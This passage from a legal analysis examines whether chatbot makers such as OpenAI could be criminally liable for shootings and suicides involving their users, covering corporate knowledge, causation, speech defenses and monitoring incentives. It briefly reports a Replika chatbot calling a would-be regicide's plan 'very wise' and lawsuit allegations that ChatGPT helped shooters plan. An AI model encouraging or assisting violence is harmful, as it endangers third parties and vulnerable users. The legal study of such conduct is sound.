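Whether anyone departed markedly from reasonable care would depend partly on what other chatbot companies were doing. If they also called the police only about credible and imminent threats, OpenAI's threshold would be hard to call a marked departure. The families would have a much stronger case if they could prove that public relations staff overruled trained investigators, but OpenAI denied to Bond that this had happened.

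Section 22.1 might be most useful in a case about the shooter's second account. If one employee knew that the system for catching banned users missed many of them, and another decided not to have anyone check for the most dangerous ones, a court could treat the knowledge and the decision as one person's conduct. There is no public evidence that this happened.

As in the United States, the harder problem is finding a duty to act. Giansante (2026) writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities to dangerous behavior. Prosecutors could try to rely on two general duties in the Criminal Code.

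Section 217 applies to people who undertake to do something when failing to do it may endanger life. But in *R. v. Browne* (1997), the Ontario Court of Appeal acquitted a man who had told his girlfriend he would take her to the hospital after she swallowed a bag of cocaine. He called a taxi rather than an ambulance, and she died. The court required something closer to a binding commitment, and OpenAI's statements about when it *may* contact the police seem weaker than what he said.

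Section 217.1 requires anyone who directs another person's work to take reasonable steps to prevent that work from causing bodily harm to anyone, including outsiders. Parliament wrote it with workplaces like Westray in mind. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's managers directed the reviewers' work and that people died because the reviewers did it badly. The obvious reply is that the harm came from the shooter, not the reviewing.

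CIPPIC suggests instead basing the charge on an act, namely designing or deploying the system. It draws an analogy with Detour Gold, a mining company that pleaded guilty after cyanide killed an employee. But Detour Gold plainly owed a duty to its own employee, and no one else had deliberately caused the death.

### Can Canada prosecute decisions made in California?

Canadian courts generally cannot convict anyone of a crime committed outside Canada, but a crime can take place in more than one country. In *Libman v. The Queen* (1985), a man's sales staff in Toronto telephoned Americans and sold them worthless mining shares, and the buyers sent their money to Central America. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Canada could try him because the offense had a "real and substantial link" to Canada.

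Tumbler Ridge is the reverse of *Libman*, since the important decisions took place abroad and the victims were in Canada. The link still looks strong. Death is part of the offense of criminal negligence causing death, and all eight victims died in British Columbia, where OpenAI was also supplying its service to the shooter. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in Ontario in 2020 over cars with software that cheated emissions tests, even though its engineers had developed that software in Germany. (The main charge was importing the cars, which gave Canada a clearer claim.)

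In a civil case in November 2025, an Ontario court allowed news publishers to pursue a copyright claim against OpenAI in the province, according to Carters' *Jurisdictional Ruling Opens Door for Canadian Copyright Claims Against AI Companies* (2026). But Lee points out in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that no Canadian court has decided whether a company can be sued in Canada for deciding in California not to warn someone.

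In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI called British Columbia's courts and jurors "best positioned to address these issues," as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Prosecutors could quote that statement, but OpenAI's preference for a Canadian civil court is not agreement to a Canadian criminal trial.

Establishing jurisdiction may be easier than obtaining evidence or collecting a fine. Canadian prosecutors would need American help to obtain OpenAI's internal messages. They could seek an executive's extradition only if the conduct was also a serious crime in the United States. American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's criminal fines, so a conviction might cost OpenAI little unless it had assets in Canada or wanted to keep doing business there.

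### Britain's corporate manslaughter law

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 no longer requires prosecutors to find a guilty director. They have to prove that:

- the organization already owed the person who died a duty of care under the civil law of negligence, for example as an employer or a supplier of services
- the way it managed or organized its activities caused the death and was a gross breach of that duty, falling far below what could reasonably be expected
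- the way senior management ran or organized those activities was a substantial element in the breach

The jury may also consider "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that encouraged the organization to break safety rules.

Cotswold Geotechnical, a firm with eight employees, was the first company convicted, in 2011. A young geologist had died when an unsupported pit collapsed on him. The judge fined the company £385,000, and the Court of Appeal upheld the fine even though it might put the firm out of business. The Ontario court in *Metron* noted that British courts were willing to bankrupt companies, and agreed that the risk of bankruptcy does not rule out a large fine.

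Prosecutors have since convicted a few dozen companies, most of them small or medium-sized. This is a disappointing record for a law meant to make large organizations easier to convict. The first prosecution of a National Health Service trust, over the death of a woman after she gave birth, ended in 2016 when the judge ordered an acquittal. Many critics blame the senior management requirement, because a large organization can argue that the fault lay with one local team. That is probably part of the reason, but small firms also do much of the most dangerous construction work.

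CAV Aerospace is the most useful exception for thinking about AI companies. In 2013 a stack of metal collapsed on a worker in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had evidence that senior managers had received repeated warnings over several years about how much stock the warehouse held. A jury convicted the company in 2015, and the judge fined it £600,000 for the manslaughter. The warnings, like those about Marjorie Knoller's dogs, concerned one specific danger and reached people who could deal with it.

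The duty of care may be a greater obstacle to prosecuting a chatbot company than the company's size. English law seldom makes anyone responsible for failing to stop another person's crime. In *Michael v. Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman told an emergency operator that her former partner had threatened to kill her. Call handlers lowered the priority of her call, and he killed her before the police came. The Supreme Court held that the police had not owed her a duty of care in negligence. A company would have an even stronger argument that it owed no duty to a stranger killed by one of its users, unless its chatbot had made the danger worse. Prosecutors could more easily establish a duty if the user died, because the company was providing the user with a service.

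### The wider rule about senior managers

The UK Parliament has also relaxed the identification doctrine. From December 2023, a company could be guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains. Since June 29, 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has applied the same rule to every crime. The manager must be acting within their actual or apparent authority, according to Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

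Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organization's activities or deciding how they should be managed. Job titles don't determine who qualifies, and a company can be guilty even if it was the victim of its own manager's crime (Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026)). Having good procedures is not a defense (Hargreaves, *Section 250* (2026)). The rule also applies to some foreign companies (O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026)).

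Tesco's store manager would come much closer to qualifying under this definition. But section 250 changes only whose guilt can make the company guilty, and one senior manager must still be guilty of the entire crime. The 2007 Act abolished the older offense of gross negligence manslaughter for companies, so courts will have to decide whether a company is again guilty of that offense when a senior manager commits it.

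The new rule does little when no manager was involved, as a British case involving a chatbot shows. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot on the app Replika about his plan, and it had called the idea "very wise." Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a person who had encouraged Chail this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Even if section 250 had been in force, it would not have made Replika's developer guilty on those facts, because the chatbot was not a senior manager and nothing suggests that any manager knew about the conversation.

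### Corporate culture in Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further. For crimes that require intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors can prove the company's mental state through its board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company's "corporate culture" encouraged, tolerated or led to the crime, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The International Trade Administration's *Business Ethics* quotes the definition of corporate culture as any "attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct, or practice" in the company or the relevant part of it. An employee must still have done the prohibited act.

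So a company with perfect written rules could be convicted if everyone there understood that they should ignore those rules. But "culture" is a vague term, and courts have rarely applied the provision. No leading case shows how much evidence would be enough.

Under the Code's separate rule for negligence, a court can find a company negligent even if no individual was, by looking at the company's conduct as a whole and "aggregating the conduct of any number" of its people (Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence*). Evidence of the company's negligence can include poor supervision or a failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people who need it. A broken escalation process closely fits the second description.

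However, these rules apply to federal crimes, and Australian states and territories prosecute most homicides under their own laws. Several have created an offense of industrial manslaughter, but those laws mainly cover work-related deaths.

### Bant's systems intentionality

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, proposes a more concrete way to find a company's state of mind. Under her theory, systems intentionality, a company shows what it intends through the systems, policies and practices it adopts and keeps using. A system is a way of getting something done, so a court can study how it works and infer what the company was trying to do and what it must have known for the system to work. The theory covers automated systems, which helps when software makes decisions that employees used to make.

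A 2024 decision by Australia's High Court, *Productivity Partners v. ACCC*, shows how a court might find fault in an organization. A college paid agents to recruit students, who took out government loans for their fees. The college knew that some agents were signing up unsuitable people. As safeguards, it phoned each new student to check on them and withdrew inactive students before they owed money. When enrollments fell, it dropped both safeguards, and many people ended up with debts for courses they never started. The court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably.

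This was a civil case, and its result did not depend on Bant's theory. The college's chief executive had also known about the risks, so the court could examine a person's state of mind. But the change to the system was also strong evidence of what the college wanted. If an AI company knew a safeguard was preventing harm but removed it because it was driving users away, a court could reason the same way.

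Bant's theory works less well for harm that nobody chose. Systems often have effects that their designers did not want and may not have noticed. A court that treated every regular effect of a system as intended would convict companies of deliberately doing things they had merely failed to prevent. The theory is most convincing when the company learned of the effect and kept the system anyway, but in those cases an employee will often have made that decision.

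### The same failure under each law

In this invented case, a company's software flags a man who is using its chatbot to plan the murder of a colleague. A reviewer reads the conversation, marks it as serious and sends it to a second team, which can close accounts and call the police. That team has 300 cases waiting and takes them in order of arrival. Its supervisor assumes that reviewers will phone about anything urgent, while the reviewers assume that the team looks at serious cases first. The vice president for safety approved this process a year ago and has never asked how long cases wait. The man keeps using the chatbot to improve his plan, and on the ninth day he kills his colleague.

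Under the identification doctrine, a court would almost certainly acquit the company. The reviewer and the supervisor are too junior for their knowledge to count as the company's, and the vice president knew nothing about the man. Section 250 would probably make no difference. The vice president is a senior manager, but approving a mediocre process falls well short of manslaughter.

Prosecutors have their best chance under Canada's section 22.1. A person who marked the conversation as serious and then left the account open for nine days might well be criminally negligent, and the court could treat the actions of the reviewer and the second team as if one person had done both. The trial would then be mostly about the vice president's conduct. If nobody had told her about the backlog and other companies worked in much the same way, her failure to ask might not be a marked departure from reasonable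 care. A monthly report showing that serious cases waited two weeks would make her conduct much harder to defend.

A British jury could easily find that the company had organized its work badly, and might find that senior management played a substantial part in this. But the judge could end the case first by ruling that the company owed the colleague no duty of care. If the man had been planning suicide instead, and had died while his case waited in the queue, the prosecution would have a much better chance.

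Australia's negligence rule fits this company's failure better than the other rules do, but a homicide prosecutor in Sydney or Melbourne would usually be working under state law and couldn't use it. The culture provision would also fit poorly, because people at this company misunderstood one another and nobody tolerated murder threats.

Bant's theory would at first help the company somewhat, since a business that pays for detection and review is evidently trying to catch dangerous users. But suppose the company had learned from an earlier near miss that serious cases were waiting for two weeks, worked out what it would cost to put them first, and decided to leave the queue as it was. The delay would then be part of how the company had chosen to operate, and a court could treat it as evidence of recklessness.

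## Proving that the system caused the death, and answering speech defenses

Knowledge alone does not make a company guilty of homicide. In the invented case of the nine-day queue, a prosecutor who proved exactly what the staff knew would still have to show that the company caused the colleague's death, even though another man chose to kill him. If a chatbot's words are the only link between the company and the death, the company can also argue that the Constitution or a federal statute protects it.

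### Factual and legal causation

A defendant is a *factual* cause of a death if the victim would not have died as they did but for the defendant's conduct. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs. Experts testified that the heroin contributed to his death but could not say he would have lived without it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to increase the dealer's sentence under a law about deaths that "result from" a drug. State courts need not follow *Burrage* in homicide cases, but many use the same test. That test could be a serious obstacle to prosecution after a suicide, because people who kill themselves have often been in distress for a long time, as OpenAI says Adam Raine had been.

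Every death has many factual causes, so the rules on *legal* causation, also called proximate cause, pick out the ones that justify punishment. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless or negligent defendant is responsible only if the death, or something much like it, was among the risks that the defendant saw or should have seen. The death also must not be "too remote or accidental" for punishment to be fair.

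Traditionally, another person's free and deliberate act breaks the causal chain between the defendant and the death. The law treats adults as choosing what they do, so a person who helps or persuades another to act is not considered to have caused the act. Helpers can instead be liable as accomplices, which usually requires intent. Without this rule, prosecutors who couldn't prove intent could charge the helper with reckless homicide. New Jersey's version of the Code explicitly requires that the death not be too "dependent on another's volitional act."

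A Florida appeals court has applied this thinking even to a careless act. In *Velazquez v. State* (1990), two men had finished a drag race when one of them turned around, sped back toward the starting line and crashed to his death. The court threw out the other driver's conviction for vehicular homicide. The race was a factual cause of the crash, but the court thought it unfair to blame one racer for what the other had chosen to do.

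The chain of causation is more likely to hold if the person who acted was a young child, was under pressure or had been deceived. It also often holds if that person was merely careless in a predictable way. This makes causation easier to prove after a crash involving a driving system than after a shooting, since a company can expect a backup driver's attention to wander.

In a Canadian prosecution over Tumbler Ridge, the court would ask whether the defendant's conduct was a significant contributing cause of the deaths. In *R. v. Maybin* (2012), two brothers in a British Columbia bar beat a man unconscious, and a bouncer then hit him in the head. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the bouncer's deliberate blow did not automatically end the brothers' responsibility. It said courts should consider whether the general nature of the later act was foreseeable and how independent it was. This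 approach is more flexible than the traditional rule, but a shooting eight months after a company banned the shooter looks much more independent of the company's conduct than the bouncer's blow was of the brothers' assault.

### How precisely a company must foresee the death

The Warner-Lambert case shows how specific foresight sometimes has to be. The company's chewing gum factory used a powdered lubricant that filled the air with dust. Its insurer had warned that the dust could explode, but the company kept production going while it changed the process. Prosecutors had two theories about what set off the fatal explosion. A broken machine part might have made a spark, or the liquid nitrogen that cooled a machine might have produced liquid oxygen, which can ignite on impact.

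In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co.* (1980), New York's highest court dismissed the indictment. The company knew the dust was dangerous, but the evidence did not show that it could have foreseen what triggered this explosion. The judges rejected the argument that creating a risk of an explosion is enough for guilt if one follows.

An AI company would compare its general knowledge that chatbots can contribute to violence to Warner-Lambert's knowledge about the dust. The result depends heavily on how specifically a court describes the event. A company could easily foresee that a chatbot would help somebody plan a shooting, but nobody could foresee the particular student, building and date. *Warner-Lambert* does not require that much detail, but it suggests that prosecutors need evidence about how the product failed, such as tests in which users got the same kind of help in the same way.

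Prosecutors can reply by citing *People v. Deitsch* (1983), in which a lower New York appeals court allowed a homicide prosecution over a worker's death in a warehouse fire. The court did not require the owners to have foreseen how the fire would start, because blocked exits would trap workers in any fire. An escalation process that never gets urgent cases to the right team is somewhat like a blocked exit, because it fails no matter what the user is planning.

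### When words led to a suicide

In July 2014, 18-year-old Conrad Roy killed himself in his truck in Massachusetts. His girlfriend, 17-year-old Michelle Carter, had spent days urging him by text to go through with it. When he became frightened and got out of the truck, she told him by phone to get back in. She then listened and did not call for help. The main evidence of what she said in the call was a text she later sent to a friend.

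The trial judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017. He reasoned that Roy had broken the chain of causation by leaving the truck, so the conviction did not rest on Carter's earlier texts. He found that she caused Roy's death by telling him to get back in and then failing to get help. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), finding that she had overpowered his will.

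A chatbot's words could have a similar effect. Some users confide in a chatbot for months and talk to it in their final minutes, and the log would be much better evidence than a text to a friend. But Carter knew that Roy was in the truck and told him to get back in. In a chatbot case, the software would produce the words, and the people whose awareness counts would probably not know about the conversation. Their own conduct, such as releasing the model, would be much further removed from the death. A case would be closer to *Carter* if a reviewer had watched a chatbot urge a user to die and had let the conversation continue.

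Not every court would go as far as Massachusetts. In *People v. Campbell* (1983), a Michigan appeals court dismissed a murder charge against a man who had encouraged a drunk acquaintance to kill himself and given him a gun. The court reasoned that hoping for the death, as he had, was not enough to make him guilty of murder.

### The Crumbley prosecutions

On November 30, 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley killed four students at his high school in Oxford, Michigan. His father, James, had bought the gun for him four days earlier, and his mother, Jennifer, had taken him to a shooting range. On the morning of the attack, a teacher found his drawing of a gun and a bleeding body, with the words "help me." The school called in both parents, who did not mention the gun and left without taking him home. In 2024, separate juries convicted each parent of four counts of involuntary manslaughter, and a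 judge sentenced each to 10 to 15 years in prison.

Ethan had pleaded guilty to murder, so the law treated the killings as his own deliberate acts. In 2023, the Michigan Court of Appeals still allowed his parents to be tried, because a jury could find that those acts were reasonably foreseeable. The judges acknowledged a concern that prosecutors might later use the decision against parents who had weaker ties to their child's crime or had received fewer warnings.

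James and Jennifer Crumbley supplied their son's gun, had a legal duty to control him, and saw an alarming drawing of his only hours before the shooting. OpenAI did not give the Tumbler Ridge shooter a gun and had no parental authority over her. Its reviewers saw her conversations eight months before the attack, and the company then closed her account. Its position would be more like the Crumbleys' if a reviewer had recognized a user's plan on the morning of an attack and the chatbot had kept helping until the afternoon. Even then, prosecutors would have to prove that the help mattered, because a shooter needs a gun but can usually carry out an attack without a chatbot.

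### Whether the chatbot's answers contributed

Prosecutors and plaintiffs sometimes blend the claim that the chatbot's answers helped or encouraged the killer with the claim that a call to the police would have saved the victims. These causation claims need different evidence, and a company could be guilty on only one of them.

The claim about answers is hard to prove in the Florida State case. Brown argues that it "seems silly" to think the shooting depended on information that anyone could find with an internet search. This argument could defeat a charge that OpenAI itself committed manslaughter. It has little force against an accomplice charge, because an accomplice's help doesn't have to be necessary.

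A prosecutor could reply that the question is whether *these* victims would have died. According to PBS, the attack took place just before lunch near the student union, and one lawsuit alleges that Phoenix Ikner had asked ChatGPT when the place was busiest. If ChatGPT's answer changed the time of the attack, the two men killed might otherwise have lived, even if Ikner would have killed somebody else. (PBS reported that Ikner had pleaded not guilty.) This argument seems right in principle, but the prosecutor would have to prove that Ikner relied on the answer, and as a student at the university he may already have known when people ate lunch.

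The effect of encouragement is even harder to trace. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the attack, cites more than 16,000 interactions over about 18 months in her complaint. FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* says it is unclear how much any of them influenced Ikner. Joshi alleges that the conversations together would have led "any thinking human" to see an imminent plan (News From The States). That could help show the attack was foreseeable, but it does not show that ChatGPT made it more likely. According to Brown, the complaint also says ChatGPT advised Ikner to see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide hotline.

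In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). (The unredacted motion became public on December 7, weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).) The plaintiffs say that updates in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier for the shooter to get. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new versions and said she would switch to another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

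The drop in use is the fact that helps OpenAI most, because it suggests that ChatGPT had less influence on her in the months before the attack. It also suggests that refusing a determined user may only send them elsewhere. The refusals are weaker evidence, since a few answers could have mattered more than 1,800 refusals. They also show how often the software reacted to something in her messages, so a jury might wonder why no one looked at the second account.

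### Whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack

British Columbia's lawsuit claims that one phone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. To prove this in a criminal trial, a prosecutor would have to show what would have happened after a call in June 2025.

1. *The report reaches the right officers.* OpenAI has to identify the user, although an account may contain little more than an email address, and the RCMP have to pass the report to officers near Tumbler Ridge.
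2. *The officers take it seriously.* They already knew about several mental health crises, as Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, points out. Adding the chats to that history might have alarmed them, or they might have thought it told them nothing new.
3. *They have the legal power to act.* Canadian police can seize guns without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to think someone is dangerous, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They can also take a person to a hospital for assessment, but CTV News reports that the hospital can release the person after 72 hours.
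4. *They find the guns.* Police had seized guns from the home about two years before the attack and later returned them to their lawful owner. But they had never seized the shotgun used at the home or the main gun used at the school, and in February 2026 they didn't know where the school gun had come from. If it wasn't in the house in June 2025, a search would have missed it.
5. *A court keeps guns away from her.* A judge must hold a hearing within 30 days of a seizure and can forbid someone to possess guns for up to five years, which would easily have covered the date of the attack. Jerry Steele, a defense lawyer, told Global News that people very rarely get seized guns back, but the owner of the guns in this house had.
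6. *She does not find another way.* She would have had eight months to get another gun or make a different plan.

If each of the six steps had a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance that all six would succeed would be about 53 percent. That would barely satisfy a civil jury, and a criminal jury should acquit. To reach 95 percent overall, each step would need a chance of more than 99 percent.

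This calculation may be too pessimistic, because the police might have prevented the attack without completing every step. A visit could have scared her out of the plan or led her mother to lock up the guns. But a jury could only guess whether a visit would have worked, and the evidence on the fourth step is still not public. In September 2026 the head of the RCMP said details of the guns would remain confidential during the investigation (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*).

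OpenAI mentioned local law enforcement, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools when it argued for moving the lawsuits to Canada, according to Weichel. The company was arguing about where to hold a trial, but its lawyers could use the same list to argue that others had better chances to stop her. Other people's failures would not excuse OpenAI if a call would have worked, because a death can have several causes. They do make it harder to be sure a call would have worked.

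There was much less time to act at Florida State. If the revealing questions came only hours before the attack, someone would have had to notice the pattern, identify Ikner and get the police to him within those hours. Joshi argues in the lawsuit that ChatGPT should have had a way to tell a human that the police might need to investigate. OpenAI has answered that it could not have known Ikner's plan and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

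### Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech in both criminal and civil cases, but it is not yet clear whether it covers a chatbot's output. In May 2025, in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's suicide, Judge Anne Conway rejected Character Technologies' speech defense "at least for now," according to AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025). She was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech organization FIRE, criticizes her analysis as cursory. FIRE also submitted a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the case settled before an appeals court could rule.

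Conway's doubt is understandable, because no person means anything by a particular chatbot reply. But people have a right to receive information, and if chatbot output had no protection, a state could make it a crime to offer a chatbot that criticizes the governor. Appeals courts will probably give the output some protection, and the important question would then be what that protection doesn't cover.

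The First Amendment does not protect incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish a call for lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Chats from months before an attack would almost never qualify. Ikner's questions came much closer to the shooting, but prosecutors would still have to prove that someone meant to cause it.

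The First Amendment also does not protect speech that is part of a crime, such as hiring a killer or telling a burglar the code to a safe. This exception doesn't require the crime to be imminent, and the Massachusetts court relied on it in *Carter*. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a nurse had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, and held that words alone could be assistance if they enabled the suicide. On that reasoning, a chatbot's sympathetic talk about death would have more protection than its instructions for suicide.

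*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the closest case about instructions. Paladin had published a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry followed the manual's advice closely when he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not block the lawsuit. Paladin later settled.

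The decision depended on Paladin's unusual agreement, made to get an early ruling on the speech question, that the court could assume it *intended* criminals to use the book to commit murder. The court warned that the First Amendment might bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. OpenAI has not conceded any such intent, and ChatGPT is not made for people who want to commit murder.

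The speech defense gets weaker as the evidence of intent gets stronger. If an executive wanted a chatbot to help killers, the First Amendment would be unlikely to protect the company. If the charge is that staff carelessly failed to predict what the chatbot would write, the company can argue that punishing carelessness would make every publisher of facts fear prosecution. *Carter* gives prosecutors some help with a carelessness charge, because involuntary manslaughter doesn't require an intent to kill, but the words in that case were a direct instruction to one vulnerable person. Prosecutors may do better to base the charge on something other than the chatbot's words, such as the company's decision to leave a dangerous user's account open. The company would probably reply that the account was dangerous only because of what the chatbot might write.

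### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. It does not affect enforcement of federal criminal law, so OpenAI could not use it as a defense against a federal charge.

State prosecutors have no such general exemption. The statute bars liability under any state law that is inconsistent with it, and courts have applied this to crimes. In 2016 a California judge dismissed state pimping charges against Backpage's chief executive and its founders because their website had published other people's ads. (Congress added an exception for some state sex trafficking and prostitution cases in 2018, but not one for homicide.)

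Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's maker depends mainly on who provided the information. The law does not protect a company from liability for content that it is responsible for creating or developing, even in part. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so the natural reading is that OpenAI at least helps to create them and Section 230 does not apply. A company could argue that the answers derive from the user's prompts and from other people's writing in the training data. That argument seems weak when the chatbot writes new sentences for a user, but it is stronger when the chatbot only quotes a web page. Particle News lists Section 230 among the defenses that OpenAI raised in the Raine lawsuit.

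A user's threatening messages are someone else's information under Section 230, but a charge based on failing to call the police would not treat the company as their publisher. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court let a woman sue a modeling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims. The court reasoned that a duty to warn would not have required the website to remove or change anything its users had posted. By that reasoning, Section 230 would not protect a company that had a duty to report a user, though prosecutors would still have to establish the duty.

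### OpenAI's motions in the Florida State lawsuits

These defenses are now before a federal court in Florida. Joshi sued in May 2026, and Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. In October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits. According to Law360, the company said that ChatGPT is not a product, in addition to making its argument about the criminal use of factual information.

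A widow suing OpenAI had already told the court that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The word "conduct" would matter if the court adopted it, because a state can more easily regulate how a company designs and runs a service than the content the service gives people. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

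A ruling would not bind the Florida courts that would hear a criminal case, but they would probably read it closely. If the judge held that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's factual answers even from a negligence claim, Florida's attorney general would struggle to base a manslaughter charge on those answers. If the judge let the suits continue, the state would have one less obstacle, but it would still need to prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt. The ruling would not help it do that, because at this stage a civil judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, including any allegation that the answers made a difference.

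## How liability for knowledge affects monitoring and reporting to police

If the law punishes companies for what they know about users, they may monitor users less. OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account and its staff reviewed it, so the victims' families can argue about what those staff concluded. A rival that never scanned for violence could have had the same user without creating any such record. The families could still accuse that company of carelessness, but they would have nobody there to accuse of knowing about the shooter.

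American internet law once gave companies a reason not to monitor what appeared on their services. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had no reason to know about. Four years later a New York judge treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, largely because Prodigy screened its bulletin boards for offensive language. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to reverse the Prodigy decision.

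### Arlen's argument

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), by the law professor Jennifer Arlen, is the classic account of how making a company automatically liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from policing them. The usual defense of this rule is that the threat of a fine makes companies police their staff. Arlen pointed out that policing affects a company's expected fines in two ways. It prevents some crimes, but it also makes the government more likely to find out about the rest, because internal investigations leave evidence. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by not policing.

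Suppose a company is fined $100 million for each conviction. If it doesn't police its employees, they commit ten crimes and the government detects one in ten, so the company expects to pay $100 million. If it does police them, they commit only six crimes, but the government detects 40 percent, so the company expects to pay $240 million. Policing prevents four crimes but adds $140 million to the company's expected fines. Doubling the fine would make this worse, because the added amount would rise to $280 million.

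One solution is to fine companies less if they police themselves. In this example, the fine for such a company would have to be below about $42 million per conviction, and lower still after counting the cost of policing. Federal sentencing guidelines offer a discount for effective compliance programs. But in a 2012 article that Diamantis quotes, Arlen argued that the discount is too small when policing makes detection much more likely.

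Arlen's model doesn't transfer exactly, because a chatbot's users are not its maker's employees. If anything, the incentive not to monitor is stronger for crimes that require knowledge. In her model, monitoring uncovers evidence of a crime that happened regardless. But when a reviewer reads a flagged conversation, the company may gain knowledge that makes it guilty of a crime it would not otherwise have committed.

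A company that stops monitoring can still face negligence charges and lawsuits, and an executive who shuts down a scanning program because of what it might find may be willfully blind. Companies also have business reasons to monitor, such as catching fraud. The incentive to avoid knowledge probably does the most harm by keeping companies from starting monitoring programs, since nobody has to explain in writing why they didn't propose one.

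### Diamantis's alternative

Diamantis argues in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that both existing American rules give companies bad incentives. Respondeat superior rewards them for keeping information scattered, while the collective knowledge doctrine pushes them to gather all of it, however burdensome that is. One court feared that attributing every employee's knowledge to a company "would likely paralyze" it.

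Diamantis thinks courts do more than add up what employees know. Suppose two tellers at different branches each hand $5,500 to the same customer, and a third employee knows that the bank must report cash withdrawals over $10,000. Together they know three facts, but someone still has to work out that the bank must file a report. Diamantis reads the First Circuit as having attributed both the facts and conclusions of this kind to the Bank of New England. If courts did this without limit, they would treat companies as having drawn every conclusion that follows from anything their employees know, which nobody can do.

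Diamantis would have courts consider two factors instead. *Effort* is what it would cost the company to set up and run a system that gathers the information and makes it usable. *Obviousness* is whether similar companies gather and process such information. The less the effort and the more obvious the information, the more readily a court should treat the company as knowing it. He wants companies to keep spending on compliance only as long as the benefit to society exceeds the cost.

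If a large chatbot company left its flags unread when eight reviewers could read them all, and its competitors read theirs, both factors would count toward knowledge. A start-up in a field where nobody employs reviewers would have a much better defense. Because effort includes the cost of building the system, a company would gain little by refusing to build a cheap one that its competitors already had. This approach deals with the incentive problem better than either existing rule.

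However, courts use the cost of a precaution and the habits of similar companies to decide whether someone was *negligent*. Critics of collective knowledge complain that it lets courts convict companies of knowing things when they were merely careless, and Diamantis's test is open to the same complaint. He replies that criminal law already accepts substitutes for knowledge if they are equally blameworthy, such as willful blindness. But unlike willful blindness, his test doesn't require anyone to believe even that the fact is probably true.

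This objection seems decisive for homicide, because the difference between recklessness and negligence depends on whether somebody saw the danger. The test is more attractive for reporting offenses that carry only a fine. Even there, it has a weakness in an industry with few companies, because none of the flags would count as obvious if all the big chatbot makers stopped reading them.

### Punishing only actual knowledge

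If companies were liable only for what their staff actually knew, a rational company would leave violent conversations to software. The software could refuse to answer, display a crisis line or suspend the account without any employee reading the conversation. The company would assign its human reviewers to problems like payment fraud and delete conversations quickly.

This would protect privacy, and few innocent people would get a visit from the police. Users could discuss violent or suicidal thoughts without worrying that a stranger would report them. But nobody would correct the software's mistakes, and the police would hear nothing about the few users who were planning to kill. A suspended user could move to another chatbot.

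### Requiring reports but not monitoring

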